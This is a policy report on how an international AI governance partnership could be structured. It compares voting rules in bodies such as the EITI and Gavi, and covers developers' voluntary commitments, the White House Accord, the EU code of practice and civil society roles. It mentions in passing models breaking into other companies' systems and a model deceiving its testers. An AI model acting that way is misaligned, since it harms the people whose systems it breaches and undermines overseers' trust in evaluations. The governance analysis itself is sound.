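The EITI also requires governments to let civil society groups take part freely and criticise how the country manages its resources. Azerbaijan lost its standing over this rule.

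In 2009 Azerbaijan became the first country to meet the EITI's requirements in full. Five years later its government began a crackdown on activists and journalists. It froze the bank accounts of NGOs, including some that worked on the EITI, and tightened the law on foreign grants. In April 2015 the EITI board downgraded the country from "compliant" to "candidate". In October 2016 the board acknowledged some progress, but gave the government about four months to remove the remaining legal obstacles to NGOs' work. The government did not do enough, so the board suspended Azerbaijan on 9 March 2017. Azerbaijan withdrew from the EITI the next day.

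Azerbaijan still secured loans for a gas pipeline to Europe, although campaigners had hoped that losing this standing would cost it such funding. The World Bank approved $800 million for the pipeline in December 2016, while the country's status was in doubt. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved another $500 million in October 2017, seven months after the withdrawal.

NGOs with only observer status could not have stopped governments and companies from overlooking the crackdown to keep an oil producer in the group, though they could have published the same complaints. The written condition on civil society probably mattered at least as much as the votes, because it gave the board a specific breach to act on. The votes, in turn, let NGOs defend that condition.

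Enforcement was slow, as the board took nearly two years to move from downgrading Azerbaijan to suspending it. The country's NGOs then lost a forum where officials had been obliged to meet them. An AI partnership that suspended the home government of a leading developer might similarly lose access to that developer's models.

### How far these cases apply to a dangerous technology

None of the four bodies controls a dangerous technology. The Global Fund distributes money, the ILO writes labour standards and the EITI sets disclosure duties. Gavi comes closest, because a faulty vaccine can injure children, but its board does not decide which vaccines are safe. UNICEF buys only vaccines that meet WHO's quality standards, and manufacturers have no vote in WHO. An AI partnership could similarly let developers vote on a research budget while an independent body judges whether a model is safe to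 release.

Sharing votes is easier in these fields partly because a board can usually correct its mistakes. People can die when a grant is late, but the Global Fund can still approve it at the next meeting. If an AI partnership's board takes too long to act on a security flaw and someone steals a model's parameters, a later vote can't undo the theft.

The voters also bring knowledge that the bodies need. Workers know whether a factory follows the rules, and patients know whether a clinic has run out of drugs. In frontier AI, the developers have most of the relevant knowledge, but they also have the conflict of interest. If every developer on a board opposed a costly test, a recusal rule like Gavi's would remove them all from the vote, but they could still refuse to provide their models. Gavi has more leverage over its suppliers because it pays for their products and can often turn to a competitor.

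A body that handles confidential papers can still include civil society while keeping out the companies that would profit from seeing them. The Gavi committee that takes commercially sensitive decisions, for example, excludes manufacturers but reserves a seat for civil society. A leak from that committee might raise the price of a vaccine, but a leaked test report on an AI model could help an attacker, so civil society members who saw such material would need the same vetting and secure systems as government staff.

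The voting rules are therefore most useful for slower work, such as adopting standards, setting budgets and deciding what to publish. The Global Fund has a rule better suited to emergencies. Between board meetings, its chair and vice-chair can take urgent action together, and if they disagree, the chair decides. They must tell the board at once and explain the urgency. The two posts alternate between the blocs, so neither bloc always has the final say. An AI partnership could give two officers the same power to send a warning about hospital software, and let the full board review their decision afterwards.

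## Decide what role companies get

A frontier developer is usually most useful to a partnership as an adviser that must supply information. Governments can then learn about unreleased models without giving the company a vote on rules that would apply to it. Developers can also sign promises about their own conduct, but these are worth little unless someone can check whether they are kept.

### Six roles, from weakest to strongest

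| Role | What a company may do | What the partnership gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted party | Comment on drafts when asked | Early notice that a rule is unworkable | Companies choose what to mention, and those with the most lobbyists reply most often |
| Observer | Attend meetings, speak and see papers | Quick answers to technical questions | Companies learn what governments are planning and disclose nothing in return |
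| Adviser with a duty to supply information | Advise, and report agreed facts on time | Regular knowledge of unreleased models | The partnership depends on the companies it oversees for its evidence |
| Co-signatory | Accept promises in its own name | Help in carrying out decisions, such as shutting a model down | The company gets good publicity whether or not it keeps its word |
| Voting member | Help to make decisions | Decisions that developers are more likely to carry out | Capture, meaning that companies steer the body meant to oversee them |
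| Funder | Pay for staff, projects or computing power | Resources that governments may not provide | Staff avoid findings that would upset a donor |

A company can hold several of these roles at once. Funders are listed last because money can bring influence that the rules neither grant nor limit. For example, an observer that pays for the testing laboratory may have more influence than a member with one of forty votes.

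Suppose a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can break into hospital software. A company that is only consulted can keep this to itself if nobody asks. An observer can attend a meeting on hospital security without mentioning the finding. An adviser with a duty to supply information would have to report it by a fixed deadline, perhaps within 24 hours.

That duty needs a legal basis outside the partnership's own rules, because a company could escape those rules by leaving. National law is the strongest basis. A contract with each developer is easier to arrange, but the developer could let it expire. Neither would reveal a danger that the developer chose not to test for, so the partnership would also need outside evaluators.

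Giving companies votes can produce standards that favour established firms. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and to vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which US law tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

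Leading AI developers could exclude open-weight competitors by voting for a rule that every developer must be able to shut down every copy of its model. No open-weight developer could comply. The rule might still be justified on safety grounds, but people with no commercial stake should decide whether it is.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Companies that co-sign an agreement make promises, and there is some evidence on how well AI developers have kept earlier ones. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), fifteen leading US companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024.

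*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on their eight commitments. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

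These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without leaving public evidence. It might also have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. The researchers acknowledge this but consider the method fair because the companies had publicly supported transparency. A partnership can avoid the problem by requiring companies to report on every promise, with a confidential channel for sensitive details.

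Twenty companies signed a second set of commitments, which dates from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

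*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published. The researchers, from the safety organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for them. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent.

The criteria draw on practice in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a new field. Many of the commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them, which is a more serious problem for a partnership. We therefore know that 12 of the 20 signatories kept the simplest promise, to publish a document, but there is little evidence of whether they follow it.

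An independent reviewer could check whether a company follows its safety framework by comparing the framework with the company's internal records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission them. But a company can easily pass a review against a vague framework, so the partnership should insist on precise wording before the review.

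### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

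1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

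The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Stan (2026) lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team | Whether the company names the team's head and says how many people it has | The team may answer to the managers whose work it checks |
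| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the date of the contract | The auditor has no deadline for finishing |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap is public and has dates | It may leave out important risks |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them | The minimum may be very low |
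| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee | Whether the committee met, if the company says so | A company that merely tried has kept its promise |

The risks the roadmaps should cover are also unsettled. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that the "key areas" the new controls must monitor are not yet fully defined.

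Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the December deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing them are unknown. Stan reports that the pledges are still voluntary.

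Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His view underrates audits, since a good auditor may find a fault that the company has missed, although the accord gives the company no new legal duty to fix it.

Under the accord, each company's auditors send their reports to a committee of the company's own board, which may have no reason to warn a health ministry abroad. A partnership could ask the six companies to send it these reports too, with trade secrets removed.

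The US government's arrangements for reviewing new models are harder to build on because it has kept them confidential. In August 2026 the White House discussed a voluntary review framework with leading developers but had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. The following month ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework. Parts of a framework may have to stay secret, such as test questions that a developer could train its model to pass. But keeping the rules secret gives an advantage to the companies that can see them, because the others cannot prepare.

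### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to consider whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as from government, universities and civil society.

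The principles cover prudence, human accountability, honesty and transparency, the environment, work, education and the fair sharing of AI's benefits. Most are too general to check. For example, nobody could prove that a company had broken the principle that "prudence at the frontier is common sense".

The guidance under each principle is more specific. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the example that anyone facing a high-stakes decision made with AI's help, such as one about medical treatment or schooling, should be able to appeal to a human. A patients' group could test this by appealing such a decision and seeing whether a person replies. But the hospital would probably run the appeals process, so a failure would not show that the AI developer had broken a promise.

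It isn't clear that the companies made a promise. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes them as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says they contributed to the text but does not mention signatures. Any partnership that wants companies to co-sign a text should publish the signatories' names with it.

The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies follow them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies cannot keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

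Confidential drafting may have helped participants speak frankly. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but outsiders cannot see which points a company opposed or whether its opposition weakened the text.

### How companies and others drafted the EU code

The European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI more openly. The code sets out one way for a developer to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the law.

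Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and elsewhere joined the process when it began in September 2024. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the code. Participants commented on three drafts, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Developers could suggest wording but did not vote on the code.

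In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had been given privileged access. The Commission had invited developers to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. In its guide to the process, the Commission had already explained that it was holding workshops for developers because the code was addressed mainly to them, and that all participants would be able to read the minutes.

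The Commission's explanation justifies asking only developers whether a test is practical or what it would cost. It is a much weaker justification for asking only them which risks the code should cover, because knowing how to build a model gives a company no special authority on how much discrimination a society should tolerate. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to a list of further risks to consider. This change suited developers, but the timing alone does not prove that their workshops caused it, since governments or the chairs may also have wanted a narrower code.

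Helping to draft the code did not persuade every company to sign it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A partnership could copy the EU's use of independent chairs and successive drafts. It should also give civil society as much time with the chairs as companies get, and publish the minutes of company meetings early enough for others to reply before the next draft.

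### What competition law lets rival developers agree

The six companies that signed the White House Accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings carry a legal risk because American and European law both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Claiming a safety purpose does not necessarily make an agreement lawful. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

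Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do no more than a standard requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the ability to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. AI developers could break the law in a similar way if they agreed that none of them would test a model more thoroughly than the accord's minimum.

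The details matter in any real case, but some kinds of cooperation are usually safer than others.

| Usually lower risk | Usually higher risk |
|---|---|
| Warning each other about a security flaw or an attack | Agreeing when to release models |
| Publishing a test method that anyone may use | Agreeing to pause training together |
| Sharing research on how to make models safer | Exchanging prices, customer lists or secret product plans |
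| Setting a minimum standard that each company may exceed | Jointly refusing to deal with a rival or supplier |

A joint pause is particularly difficult. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have supported the idea. If their companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a customer or competitor could accuse them of restricting output. They would face much less risk if a government required the pause by law. Encouragement from an international partnership would not give them the same protection, because a partnership cannot suspend its members' competition laws.

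OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said collective safety mattered more than obtaining an antitrust exemption. Safety may be a good reason to start collaborating, but it is not a legal defence against an antitrust claim.

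Kitson also describes a proposal by two US senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, for a limited antitrust exemption covering data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would help with many alerts, but as described, it would not clearly cover a warning that a model deceives its testers, and it would not cover a joint pause. The oil companies' antitrust defence goes further because it also protects joint action under a plan that officials have approved.

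The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a regular place to cooperate. Its founders announced plans to work on safety standards and evaluations and to support the efforts of governments, the G7 and the OECD. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A partnership's alert desk could use the forum to reach several leading developers at once.

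But the Forum has no public authority. It cannot fine a company for hiding an incident or make one hand over a model, and membership does not exempt companies from competition law. It also represents only its own members, so a partnership that let it choose every company representative would leave out most smaller developers.

### Safeguards and the signs that they are failing

An AI company should recuse itself from decisions about its own models or a direct competitor's, as vaccine makers must under Gavi's recusal rule. If a year's minutes record no recusals, companies are probably interpreting the rule too narrowly. Another warning sign is a government delegate who repeatedly reads out arguments supplied by a company.

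Company advisers should declare their employer, shares, research grants, free computing power and recent jobs. The partnership should also publish each company's comments on a draft, apart from security details and trade secrets, and explain any changes it makes in response. If a later draft drops an important duty and no published comment or explanation accounts for the change, companies may be lobbying outside the official process.

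Companies should pay into a common fund under a formula fixed for several years, and they should have no right to choose projects. Drug companies' fees provide most of the European Medicines Agency's income, but EU law sets those fees, so a company cannot withhold them because it dislikes a decision. A simple limit is that no company should contribute more each year than the partnership holds in reserve. A partnership with €1 million in reserve could then lose a donor that pays €1 million a year and still have a year to find a replacement. These safeguards are failing if staff postpone an evaluation because a donor has complained.

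Advisory seats should rotate every two or three years, with only some changing at once so that the group keeps experienced members. Companies should have to supply information whether or not they hold a seat, because the company with the most dangerous model may not hold one that year. Rotation achieves little if the same company's staff keep writing the first drafts.

Smaller companies and open-weight developers need reserved seats and help with the cost of attending. The rules should depend on what a model can do, so that a start-up with a weak model does not face the same tests as a frontier laboratory. Before adopting a standard, the secretariat should ask several companies that did not help draft it to try to meet it. If none of them can, it should ask independent experts whether each requirement is necessary for safety.

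## Decide what role civil society gets

Civil society groups can offer a partnership scrutiny by people who don't profit from AI, early knowledge of harm, and some public trust, though they cannot give it an unreleased model or order a hospital to update its software. The partnership should let them choose their own representatives, publish their disagreements and ask for a review. Without these rights, their presence may do little more than make the partnership look as if civil society approves of it.

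### Who counts as civil society

Civil society includes groups that agree on very little. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and Pause AI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. They all want humans to stay in charge of AI, but a teachers' union and a church group may want different rules for a school chatbot.

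| Group | What it can contribute | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rights groups | Legal analysis; records of surveillance, censorship and discrimination | Whether it works in the countries where the harm happens |
| Trade unions | Reports from people who use AI at work or lose work to it | Whether anyone speaks for freelancers and other non-members |
| AI safety organisations | Technical analysis of frontier models | Whether developers fund it |
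| Academics | Research methods and measurement | Company grants, consultancy and free computing power |
| Affected communities | First-hand knowledge of what a system does to people | Who chose the spokesperson |

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI published between July and October 2026. The signatories of all four wanted independent oversight, but few people signed more than one letter. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed the first letter wanted the US government to help buy time to deal with the risks. The 84 signatories of another, mostly from outside Europe and North America, were more concerned about inequality and weak regulators.

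Pielemeier sees a serious lack of coordination, but he has a reason to, since he directs an organisation that helped to run one of the letters and works to bring such groups together. Some of the separation is unsurprising because one letter was specifically for company employees. Still, his comparison is good evidence against giving civil society a single seat. Whoever held it would also have to speak for groups such as the coalition of more than 50 organisations and experts that wants ten specific measures to protect children (Save the Children, *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children*, 2026). Governments could then treat one person's priorities as the view of all civil society.

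### Independent scrutiny

Outsiders have found weaknesses in what AI companies publish. SaferAI, for example, gave low scores to companies' published safety frameworks. But there is much less evidence that civil society can scrutinise a developer from a seat on an international body.

Founders also cannot assume that governments will allow such scrutiny. *Explaining the transnational design of international organizations* (2014), which Jonas Tallberg co-wrote, tracked the formal access that NGOs, companies and foundations had to 298 bodies in 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. Access grew in every policy area and region. Differences in access depended mostly on whether the organisation needed what outsiders could supply, how democratic its members were, and how much governments worried about their sovereignty. A general belief in participation mattered less than earlier research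 had suggested.

Governments may welcome civil society's help with a policy toolkit but resist it in a meeting about cyberattacks. Founders who want civil society to scrutinize such meetings should write that role into the founding text while they still have bargaining power.

Independence also depends on funding. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for GPAI's Montreal centre that includes advice for NGOs. Two Microsoft employees sat on the project's advisory group. The authors disclosed the funding and declared no conflicts of interest, and nothing suggests that Google changed their conclusions. A partnership should require the same disclosure from any group that reviews a developer's work, and should not choose a reviewer paid by that developer.

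### Knowledge of harms

The best evidence on how NGOs gain influence comes from *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015). They surveyed a random sample of 900 NGOs involved in the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States. The 423 that replied rated their own influence from 1 to 10.

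NGOs that supplied expertise, or information about the needs of affected people, tended to get more access to officials, and with it more influence. This pattern held in the UN and UNEP, and partly in the regional organisations. The researchers found little or mixed support for the idea that money, public campaigns or alliances with other NGOs explained influence.

But access often brought little influence, as the figures for 285 of the NGOs show.

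| | UN central bodies | UNEP | Three regional organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGOs | 173 | 55 | 57 |
| Had some or many opportunities for access | 71% | 76% | 88% |
| Rated their influence at 5 or below | 55% | 75% | 47% |

At UNEP, these percentages mean that at least 28 of the 55 NGOs had access but little influence.

Self-ratings are an imperfect measure, although 19 interviews with UN and government officials gave no sign that particular kinds of NGO exaggerated. The survey counted business associations as NGOs, and it may have missed the poorest groups, since about half of those that declined the telephone survey said they lacked the resources to take part. Most importantly, influence does not prove that the information was accurate. Tallberg and colleagues expect NGOs to select facts that help their cause, as other lobbyists do.

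AI partnerships have good reason to include people who see released models in use. A nurses' union may learn before the developer does that a system gives unsafe advice about doses. Charities could similarly have warned the Financial Action Task Force how banks would react to its rule on non-profits. But unions and charities are unlikely to know anything about unreleased models.

NGOs have most influence early in a decision, according to *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the survey's lessons. Before it drafts a standard, a partnership should therefore ask NGOs what to test, because by the time there is a final text, governments may have little room to change it.

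### Legitimacy

Experiments suggest that civil society's presence affects public support. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* reports three survey experiments on climate policy. In the first, people favoured civil society involvement. In the other two, support rose when governments added civil society and fell when they excluded it, and people paid more attention to these changes than to a fixed arrangement. Gampfer, one of the researchers, concluded that excluding civil society to make negotiations "leaner" would reduce legitimacy, at least in democracies.

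Anyone restructuring GPAI should be wary of removing the seats civil society already has. A partnership that grew out of the Paris Declaration could gain support by adding civil society seats, since the Dutch government's list of the declaration's signatories includes no civil society groups.

People care about more than who has a seat. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* reports that, in a survey experiment in four countries, both an organisation's procedures and its results affected whether people considered it legitimate. Fewer of its qualities mattered in security and climate policy than in economic policy. If a partnership fails to pass on a warning about hospital software, having NGOs on its board is unlikely to win people over.

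Civil society groups can also damage an organisation's reputation. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) tested messages about five international organisations on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society affected people's views more than the organisations' own messages did. So if a respected group resigns in protest, a press release from the secretariat may do little to repair the harm.

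None of these experiments tested an AI partnership. They also measured the opinions of individuals rather than governments, and a government left out of the partnership may care more about receiving its warnings than about which NGOs attend its meetings.

### How the OECD's stakeholder groups work

The OECD has worked with organised stakeholder groups for decades. Its working party on AI recognises four, which the OECD's *About AIGO* lists as Business at OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee, the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee. They take part in the working party's meetings and nominate experts to its advisory network.

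CSISAC is open to people and organisations that endorse its founding declaration, show a commitment to the public interest, and do not represent a business, a technical organisation or a government. Civil society had sought equal participation since the 1990s, and the OECD recognised CSISAC after a ministerial meeting in Seoul in 2008. The OECD Council formally recognised the technical group in January 2009, according to the Internet Society (2011).

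Each group can appoint two members to each of the network's expert groups, and may add observers, who have almost the same rights. But under the network's terms of reference (OECD, 2024), each expert group's co-chairs, whom the OECD's staff select, make the final choice. The co-chairs also decide each year whether an expert stays, and CSISAC can only make a recommendation. Experts see drafts and meeting summaries but cannot share them without permission, which may prevent them from asking their own organisations for advice.

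A 2011 dispute shows the limits of this access. CSISAC refused to endorse the OECD's draft principles for internet policy, warning in *Civil Society Coalition Declines to Endorse OECD Communiqué* (2011) that they could undermine free expression and privacy. It also objected to "voluntary" filtering and blocking of online content. Governments, companies and technical experts reopened negotiations to address these concerns, but EFF, a digital rights group and CSISAC member, reported that they could not agree on a text. Marzouki (2011) told other campaigners in *CSISAC Press Release on OECD Communique on Internet Policy-Making Principles* that the business and technical groups had endorsed the final version. CSISAC refused again, and governments went ahead without its endorsement.

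CSISAC's objection therefore led the governments to reopen the draft but did not stop it. CSISAC (2011) thanked them for reopening it and said it would keep working with them.

CSISAC later helped with the OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019. The OECD lists two people from CSISAC among the experts who prepared them, alongside representatives of trade unions, the technical community and companies such as IBM and Microsoft. The G20 then took its own AI principles directly from the OECD's.

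The OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021) calls this process good practice and reports that the business, union and civil society groups were satisfied with their role in the committee's work. This is good evidence that they had access but weaker evidence that they had influence, because the OECD was evaluating itself and the evaluation's summary does not identify anything that civil society changed in the principles. The evaluation also recommends regular reviews of which civil society groups take part and whether they represent a balance of interests.

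### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016 to work with researchers and civil society. Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from it on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members disagreed too much to produce anything useful to Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reports that it thought the partnership was unlikely ever to support such a ban.

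Better rules, such as requiring companies to reply in writing to each recommendation, might have answered the complaint about influence. But no rule would have made companies vote to ban a technology they sell, so Access Now may have been right to campaign elsewhere.

The Partnership on AI has continued to grow. In 2023 it published guidance on AI-generated media, with support from OpenAI, TikTok and the human rights group Witness. Its *Global Consensus on AI is Fragmented. PAI has a Plan* reports that the partnership launched a European steering committee in 2025, its first outside the United States, and has more than 20 partners in Britain and the rest of Europe, including Google DeepMind, the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Other civil society groups evidently still find membership worthwhile, but a longer list of partners does not address Access Now's complaint about influence. The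 partnership could address it better by publishing a yearly list of company practices that changed on its advice.

### Groups that want frontier development to stop

On 29 September 2026 civil society groups called for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the coalition. The full statement, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), sets five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

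- independent assessment of models before release, with access for regulators
- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental checks, with civil and criminal liability
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

A partnership that works with developers can include civil society groups that want slower AI development, as long as joining does not imply approval of frontier development. These groups' conditions, which include companies cooperating fully with independent assessors, overlap with the partnership's likely tasks. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reports that the heads of three leading developers also want slower development.

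The campaigners have reasons to be careful. If they help write a release test, a developer whose model passes can claim that its critics accepted the release. Many also distrust the companies' motives. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future took the companies' warnings seriously but said the industry could not regulate itself. The partnership should therefore let groups choose their tasks, so that a group could help with incident reports and stay out of release standards without losing its seat.

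Developers may be reluctant to share information with people who want to shut down their main business. Confidentiality rules can reduce the risk of leaks but not this reluctance. That is another reason to make companies' reporting duties legally binding.

Other groups would fit into the partnership more easily. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) recommends focusing on a few goals achievable within two years, including standard incident reporting, with "middle powers" leading. If the founders invited only groups like this one, they would have easier meetings but lose the critics most likely to question the partnership's assumptions.

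### What participation costs

Consultation takes time, and it may have contributed to the late publication of the EU's code of practice. A few weeks of consultation may improve a testing standard, but an alert about hospital software cannot wait that long. Civil society should help write the rules for alerts and review the alerts afterwards, but not approve each one before it goes out.

Unequal resources are harder to deal with. Business at OECD's *2024 Policy Group Profiles* (2024) describes a network of national federations that represent over 10 million companies, while CSISAC has relied on foundations and other donors. The OECD's expert network normally pays neither fees nor travel costs, and expects at least two and a half hours' work a month for each expert group. A small charity has to take that time from its other work, whereas a company can treat it as part of a lobbyist's job.

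The most serious risk for civil society groups is that their names may lend credibility to decisions they did not influence. One warning sign is a report that includes thanks to civil society for its contribution but no examples of anything that changed as a result.

### Terms for civil society seats

Civil society groups should elect their own representatives, as the Global Fund's constituencies do, because governments may otherwise choose the groups that criticise them least. Elections can still favour large organisations from rich countries. Separate seats for rights groups, trade unions, safety researchers and affected communities would help, with at least one seat for a group from a country with no frontier developer. The partnership should publish who was eligible to vote.

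The partnership should also pay civil society representatives for their time and travel. Eight people working 40 days a year at €500 a day would cost €160,000, plus travel. But representatives may hesitate to criticise the body that pays them. Fixing the payment for a whole term would reduce this risk, because nobody could withdraw it after an unwelcome statement.

Some representatives will need security clearance to see test results that could help an attacker, but clearance can make it harder to consult the people they represent. In British cases that involve secret evidence, cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the person excluded from the hearing. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally need permission to discuss the case with that person. A partnership should clear at least three civil society representatives so that they can consult one another. They could then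 state publicly whether governments had acted on a dangerous finding, without revealing the finding itself. A government that refuses someone clearance should have to explain why to the other members, because it could otherwise use vetting to exclude critics.

Every participant should have the right to attach a short dissent to a report and have both published on the same day. Under the OECD network's rules, "rough consensus" needs only half the participants plus one, so 11 members of a group of 20 could approve a text that the other nine opposed. The OECD's staff may describe a disagreement neutrally, but the people who disagree can explain it better. The right to dissent also lets participants object without resigning. Dissents may embarrass the partnership, and they should leave out security details.

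Civil society should also be able to trigger a review. At the ILO, a trade union or employers' organisation can complain that a government is not applying a convention it has ratified. If the government does not give a satisfactory answer, the Governing Body can publish the complaint. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, accepts requests from as few as two people who believe a Bank project has harmed them, although the Bank's board decides whether to investigate.

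An AI partnership could combine the two approaches. For example, if nurses' unions in two countries showed that the same model had given unsafe advice about doses, the secretariat would have 30 days to order a new evaluation or publish its reasons for refusing. The developer could comment on the request but not block it. Requiring evidence from at least two countries would deter frivolous requests, but it could exclude a community whose problem is local. The secretariat should therefore be free to accept a strong case from a single country.

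## Secure direct contact with frontier AI development

A partnership has direct contact with frontier AI development when it learns about models, incidents and plans before they are public and early enough to act on them. For example, it might know in March that a developer expects to finish training a stronger model in June, and that a test version has already broken into another company's computers.

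Governments can get this kind of knowledge through five channels.

| Channel | Depth | Delay | Independence from developers | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Whatever the company chooses to describe | Usually months | None | The company |
| Testing by national institutes | How a model behaves, but little about its training | Often shortly before release | Good | The company or the institute's government |
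| Embedded assessors | Training runs, internal data and conversations with staff | Short for the assessors, months for everyone else | Partial | The company |
| Legal compulsion | Documents, source code and the model itself | Weeks or months after a request | Strong | Courts and legislators; a company that leaves the market |
| Joint development | Everything about the partnership's own model | None | Strong, but members would be judging their own work | Members that stop paying; chip suppliers |

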